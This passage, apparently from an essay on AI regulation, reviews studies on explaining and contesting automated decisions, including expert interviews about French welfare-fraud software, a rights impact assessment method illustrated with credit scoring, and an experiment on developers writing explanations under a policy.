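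In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) recommend early participation for public systems, based partly on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation. The experts came from European universities and public institutions, and some had helped write the EU's AI ethics guidelines. In sessions of about 90 minutes, they sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions and commented on a map of 648 research papers. They also discussed software that the French family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. It covers 13 million households, and the agency flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation.

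Schmude and colleagues use their interviews to distinguish descriptive explainability, which concerns how a system works technically, from normative explainability, which concerns the norms and reasons behind its decisions and use, including who is in charge. The factual letter is mostly descriptive, and the fuller one adds a normative reason. One expert observed that legal writers expect an explanation to give reasons for a decision, but it is unclear how far current technical methods can do that.

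The experts doubted that any explanation would be enough if the policy behind a system was bad. One, asked to advise a fictional claimant whom the software had flagged, replied that the claimant "doesn't stand a chance" because the model's indicators were biased against people like her. This expert thought the system "was badly designed on purpose". Another pointed out that politicians, rather than the agency, can make the decisions behind such a design. For this reason, several experts put more hope in collective challenges to a pattern of decisions, such as class actions, than in individual complaints.

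Schmude and colleagues suggest participants should discuss a system's values and policies rather than its technical details. Citizens' assemblies could hold these discussions, and advocacy groups could speak for people who can't take part fully, such as children. The researchers expect that decisions would then be more acceptable and fewer people would contest them. One expert had warned that an agency that made its system properly contestable would be "submerged by requests and contestation".

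However, people may complain less because the system is better or because the agency can now reply that citizens approved it, so fewer complaints aren't necessarily a good sign. The interviews don't show that participation works, since the experts gave opinions about it and nobody tried it. If the political choice of values is the problem, as it may be with the French software, settling the values early could make a bad choice harder to change.

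### Rating rights without averaging them

A fundamental rights impact assessment is one way to examine values before a system is in use. The assessor goes through people's legal rights and estimates how badly the system could affect each one. The AI Act will require some deployers, including banks that use AI for credit scoring, to do this from December 2027.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that Alessandro Mantelero set out in a May 2026 note for the European Commission's research department. The note is meant to help researchers applying for EU funding for projects involving AI. It carries a disclaimer that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", and it can't create new obligations for EU funding bodies. But it includes a checklist under which ethics reviewers are to ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks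 one, and an annex lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumers' rights.

Mantelero's method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, and how hard it would be to remedy. The method uses no numerical scores and no overall average. Mantelero criticises data protection assessments for judging other rights in terms of data protection, which obscures how the assessor reached a conclusion about those rights.

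Refusing to average has a clear advantage. Suppose a lender can rely on credit records alone or also read applicants' bank statements. The statements reveal a lot about people's private lives, but they help the lender recognise good payers with short credit records, many of whom are immigrants. The last row shows the result of averaging if low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Risk to | Credit records only | Bank statements too |
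|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Low |
| Average, which the method forbids | Medium | Medium |

The average makes the two systems look the same, while the separate ratings show that they threaten different people in different ways. But the ratings don't show which system the lender should pick. The lender still has to decide whether the gain for immigrants is worth the loss of privacy for everybody, and averaging the ratings would be a poor way to decide that.

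Assigning each rating also involves some weighing. A small chance that a data leak ruins a few people's lives and a large chance that it embarrasses thousands might both count as a "medium" risk to privacy. An assessor who rates them the same has weighed severity against likelihood and the number of people affected, even without a written formula. The assessor also decides where "high" ends and "very high" begins.

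So the method mostly moves the problem of weighing values rather than avoiding it. This is still worthwhile, because a good score for one right can't hide a bad score for another, and the final choice between them is visible. The lender should then record that choice and the reasons for it. That record could supply the value and the definition for the fuller letter.

### From a stated value to a readable letter

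Even after a lender has settled its values, a software developer will often have to write the explanations. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well developers write them when they have a policy to follow. The participants were 194 graduate students on a course about building machine-learning software, most with relevant experience from internships, research or jobs. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations for a device that checks eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes.

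In the first experiment, 124 participants received either a short policy or a detailed one. Some versions stated a purpose, either preserving people's dignity or helping people work effectively with AI, and others stated none. Nahar and colleagues found no difference between the groups given different purposes, and the detailed policy barely improved compliance. Telling developers which value their explanations should serve therefore seems not to have changed what they wrote.

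In the second experiment, another 70 participants received the detailed policy, and this time their grades depended on following it. They complied with more of it, but the explanations for patients hardly became easier to understand.

| | Policy as guidance | Policy enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 124 | 70 |
| Patient explanations that required knowledge of machine learning | 88% | 86% |

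Even with enforcement, only 20% met the policy's requirement to report which personal data the device had used. One participant in the study printed a row of SHAP numbers for the pixels along the top edge of the photograph. One of the few good explanations named the patient's condition, said it was serious and urged them to see an eye specialist.

Apart from the change in enforcement, the second group also knew that they were writing for nurses and patients, while the first group had to choose their own readers. Students with no medical training or access to patients may also do worse than a company's staff would. Still, many participants met a requirement in a way that did little for its purpose. If the law required value-based explanations, a lender could do the same by pasting one sentence about responsible lending into every refusal.

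A regulator could make this harder by testing whether letters work, in addition to checking what they contain. It could show a sample to people who have applied for loans and ask them what the lender was trying to achieve, how it measured this, and what they would say if they wanted to object. Readers of the values-only letter could not answer the second question and would have very little to say to the third.
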